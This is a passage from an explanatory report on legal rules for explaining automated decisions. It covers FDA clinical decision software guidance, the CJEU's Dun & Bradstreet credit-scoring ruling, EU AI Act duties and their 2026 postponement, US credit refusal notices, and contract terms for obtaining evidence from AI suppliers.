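| US credit refusal notices | The lender gives the applicant its main reasons | The applicant can correct errors or object | Yes |

None of these rules requires anyone to prove that a system's outcomes are fair between groups.

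### US medical software: an explanation in place of a review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. Excluded software does not need FDA review before it goes on sale. To qualify, it must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals, or patterns such as continuous readings from a monitor.
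2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It aims to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. To meet the fourth, it recommends that developers tell clinicians:

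- what the software is for, and which users and patients it suits;
- which inputs it needs, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies;
- which facts about this patient bear on the recommendation, including any missing or unexpected data.

This is far more than a line such as "main factor: breathing rate". It includes performance evidence, so a doctor could notice that the studies had few patients like hers. But the FDA sets no minimum for those results and, if the software qualifies, does not check them before the software is sold.

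Two of the FDA's examples show how the fourth criterion applies. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's records to a named guideline can qualify, because the doctor can look up the guideline and see whether the patient fits it. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not qualify, although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and summarized its performance. They did not adequately disclose which inputs it uses, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation. The mammogram software might well be the more accurate of the two, but it remains a device because a doctor cannot review the basis for its recommendation.

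Urgent uses fail the fourth criterion however good the explanation is, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA also cites automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared. It considers this bias stronger when people must act quickly. The time frame of a prediction can therefore determine whether the FDA intends to enforce its device rules. It does not intend to enforce them against software that uses smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to predict future heart problems, but it does intend to if the software uses the same inputs to predict heart problems in the next 24 hours.

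### Whether clinicians can replace the reviewer

The exclusion makes sense for advice that a clinician can confirm, such as the dose warning discussed earlier. An FDA review would add cost and delay for little extra safety, and the agency's staff could spend that time on software that clinicians cannot check. As a safeguard, Congress allowed the health secretary to bring software back under the device rules after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

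The weakness is that clinicians who can check the advice may not. The fourth criterion concerns the developer's intent, and the FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether their explanations work for users. The agency cites automation bias mainly as a reason to exclude urgent decisions, but people in the fact-checking experiment accepted many wrong verdicts when nothing was urgent. Clinicians also cannot verify a developer's account of its own studies by reading the label.

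The exclusion is therefore much easier to defend for software that applies a published guideline than for a statistical model. The FDA allows excluded software to use machine learning, but a doctor who understands where such a model's recommendation came from may still be unable to tell whether it is right for the patient.

The exclusion does not cover the hospital's alert. The FDA gives a similar example of software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration and alert a professional, which fails all four criteria. The vendor could not change this by improving the explanation, because the nurse has only 30 minutes to get a doctor to the patient. By the same reasoning, software that calculated the National Early Warning Score and raised an alarm would probably be a device too, even though any nurse can check the addition.

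The vendor would instead need to seek FDA clearance, as AgileMD did for eCART. Clearance would give the hospital performance evidence that an outside body has examined. It would not show that the hospital's own claim about the alert is true or that the alert helps nurses make better decisions.

### The Court of Justice on automated credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading ruling on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

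An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how she had been assessed, Dun & Bradstreet said little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. There were also clear signs that its information was wrong. The score it disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford the contract.

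The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" rules out an unfaithful explanation. The court also held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, since a person could not readily understand either. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court suggests telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years."

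The right to an explanation exists mainly to let people state their view and contest the decision. CK could learn from the explanation about her address that the company had the wrong moving date. She could not learn from it whether people who have moved recently are less likely to pay their phone bills. The company could therefore comply by accurately explaining its score, even if the score did not predict payment.

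An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive more, including a list of the scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the company treated her data as it treated other people's, but not whether the scores were accurate. To test accuracy, someone would also need to know which of those people paid their bills.

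If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude trade secrets from the right to an explanation.

The ruling applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, which may include some uses of decision support. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling may therefore still apply when an employee approves whatever the score recommends.

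### The AI Act's three separate duties

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also covers decisions in which a person plays a real part. Three of its articles concern different claims about "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, welfare and medicine.

- **Accuracy (Article 15):** The system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and the developer must state that level in the instructions.
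- **Human oversight (Article 14):** The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override it.
- **Explanation (Article 86):** A person whom a decision seriously affects can ask the organization that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring proof of correctness, but it sets no numerical threshold, and developers of most credit and hiring systems will assess their own compliance. This leaves them much of the freedom that Yorke found in other policy documents. Article 14 gives staff the means to catch errors but doesn't expressly require anyone to measure whether they do. Article 86 gives the affected person grounds for an objection. A bank could satisfy Article 86 by accurately describing the part a poor score played in its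 decision.

Parliament and the member states postponed most of these duties in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, moved the main rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 15, to two later dates:

- **December 2, 2027**, for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include employment, access to essential services and law enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The original date was August 2, 2026.
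- **August 2, 2028**, for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original date was August 2, 2027.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Omnibus neither amends it nor includes it among the postponed rules, and the AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right will have practical effect only from the later date. That reading seems more likely, because anyone relying on Article 86 today would have to argue that a system can be high-risk before the classification rules apply.

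The AI Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the designs don't change. Until then, a city could keep using an existing welfare-fraud model without meeting Article 15, although data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

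If the hospital were in the EU, the AI Act's requirements for medical devices would probably apply to its alert from August 2028. A patient whose deterioration the alert missed would have a right to an explanation under Article 86 only if the alert also counted as an Annex III system.

The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias and correct it. The Omnibus already allows organizations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the new provision expressly creates no duty to do so for systems that are not high-risk. Organizations must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus removed the duty to ensure a sufficient level of it.

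### Explaining a credit decision or justifying it

Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that it therefore does not apply to consumer credit, where a 2023 directive requires lenders to explain an automated assessment of creditworthiness, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision. Under the directive, member states should apply it from November 20, 2026.

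Górski also argues that the right to an explanation should cover a legal justification as well as an account of the model. If a lender told an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, the applicant would still not know whether the law allows a lender to count age in that way.

The applicant would benefit from having both a justification and a faithful explanation, but a justification could not replace the explanation. A lender's lawyers can usually find an acceptable reason for refusing someone with modest savings, even if the model rejected the application because of the person's postcode. The CJEU protects people against this substitution by insisting on an explanation of what the company "actually applied", and a broader right to justification should keep that protection.

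### US credit refusals

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Telling applicants that they did not reach the required score is not specific enough. Like the GDPR right, the notice helps people correct mistakes and challenge decisions, but it does not show that the lender's model predicts repayment well.

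An accurate reason for refusing a loan does not show that the lender treats groups fairly. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for loans that they would repay. The lender refuses 100 people in Group A and 200 in Group B because they have spent too little time at their current address. All 300 receive a letter stating this reason. Each can check it, but nobody can tell from a letter that the lender refuses creditworthy people in Group B twice as often. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, requires figures for groups but no reason for any individual rejection.

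The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, had explained in two circulars how the duty to give reasons applies to AI. The first, from 2022, covered lenders that use complex algorithms in any part of a credit decision, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. Under the second, which the CFPB (2024) first released in September 2023, lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if those reasons were not the specific and accurate ones.

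The CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, and the law firm WBK reports that the bureau withdrew multiple guidance items on refusals by AI. The regulation still requires lenders to give specific reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's interpretation of that duty.

The rules on fairness have changed more. Regulation B used to recognize **disparate impact**: a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking policy if it harmed a protected group and had no legitimate business justification. The lender in the example might therefore have had to justify its use of time at an address. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule effective from July 21, 2026 expressly eliminates this test. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged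 groups. None of these changes removes the duty to explain a refusal.

Under the CFPB's current reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must still give each refused applicant a reason, but a difference in outcomes between groups is no longer enough to establish a violation. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal. It is unclear whether courts will agree with this reading, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

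Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rollback of fair lending rules. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the one that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on October 29. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* identifies this case as the second challenge. A lender that stopped comparing outcomes between groups now would have no evidence to defend itself if the old test returned, and no way to notice a fault like the one in the example.

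### Getting the evidence from the supplier

In the Austrian case, the company that had to explain the score had also calculated it. More often, a bank or hospital has to answer for a decision while its supplier holds the model, the training data and the test results. A lender that buys a score and receives only the number 540 cannot give an applicant the true reasons for a refusal.

The AI Act will close part of this gap. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them clear enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards to accompany explanation methods as one way to help meet that duty. The Omnibus adds fines for companies that break certain duties to share information, but those duties mainly protect firms that build or substantially alter a system, and do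 less for a bank that only uses one. Neither those duties nor Article 13 will apply before December 2027.

Until then, and in the US, buyers have to obtain the evidence by contract. A good contract would cover the following:

- **Test results:** The supplier provides counts as well as percentages for the exact version it is selling, with the reference answer, the exclusions and the results for each group.
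- **Permission to test:** The buyer may run the system silently on its own cases, enter altered copies of a case to see what changes, and show the results to regulators.
- **Reasons:** The supplier names the explanation method and any baseline it uses, provides the results of faithfulness tests, and generates each explanation from the version that produced the output.
- **Records:** The supplier keeps the inputs, output, version and settings for every case for as long as someone could challenge the decision.
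- **Changes:** The supplier gives notice before it changes the model or cut-off, and the buyer can keep the old version until it has tested the new one.
- **Challenges:** The supplier answers questions about a disputed case quickly enough for the buyer to meet its own legal deadline.
- **Trade secrets:** An independent reviewer can see anything the supplier will not show the buyer, and the supplier gives protected material to a court or regulator when the law requires it.
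- **Poor performance:** The buyer can suspend the system and end the contract without penalty if results fall below an agreed limit, such as the hospital's 70% sensitivity.

A small hospital may have little power to demand all this from a large supplier, but it can negotiate jointly with other hospitals. It should prioritize permission to test the system, because its own results can reveal problems that the supplier has missed or would prefer not to report. A US lender has less room to compromise on reasons, because it cannot write a lawful refusal notice based on a score without the true reasons behind it. If the supplier will not provide them, the lender should not use that score to refuse anyone.
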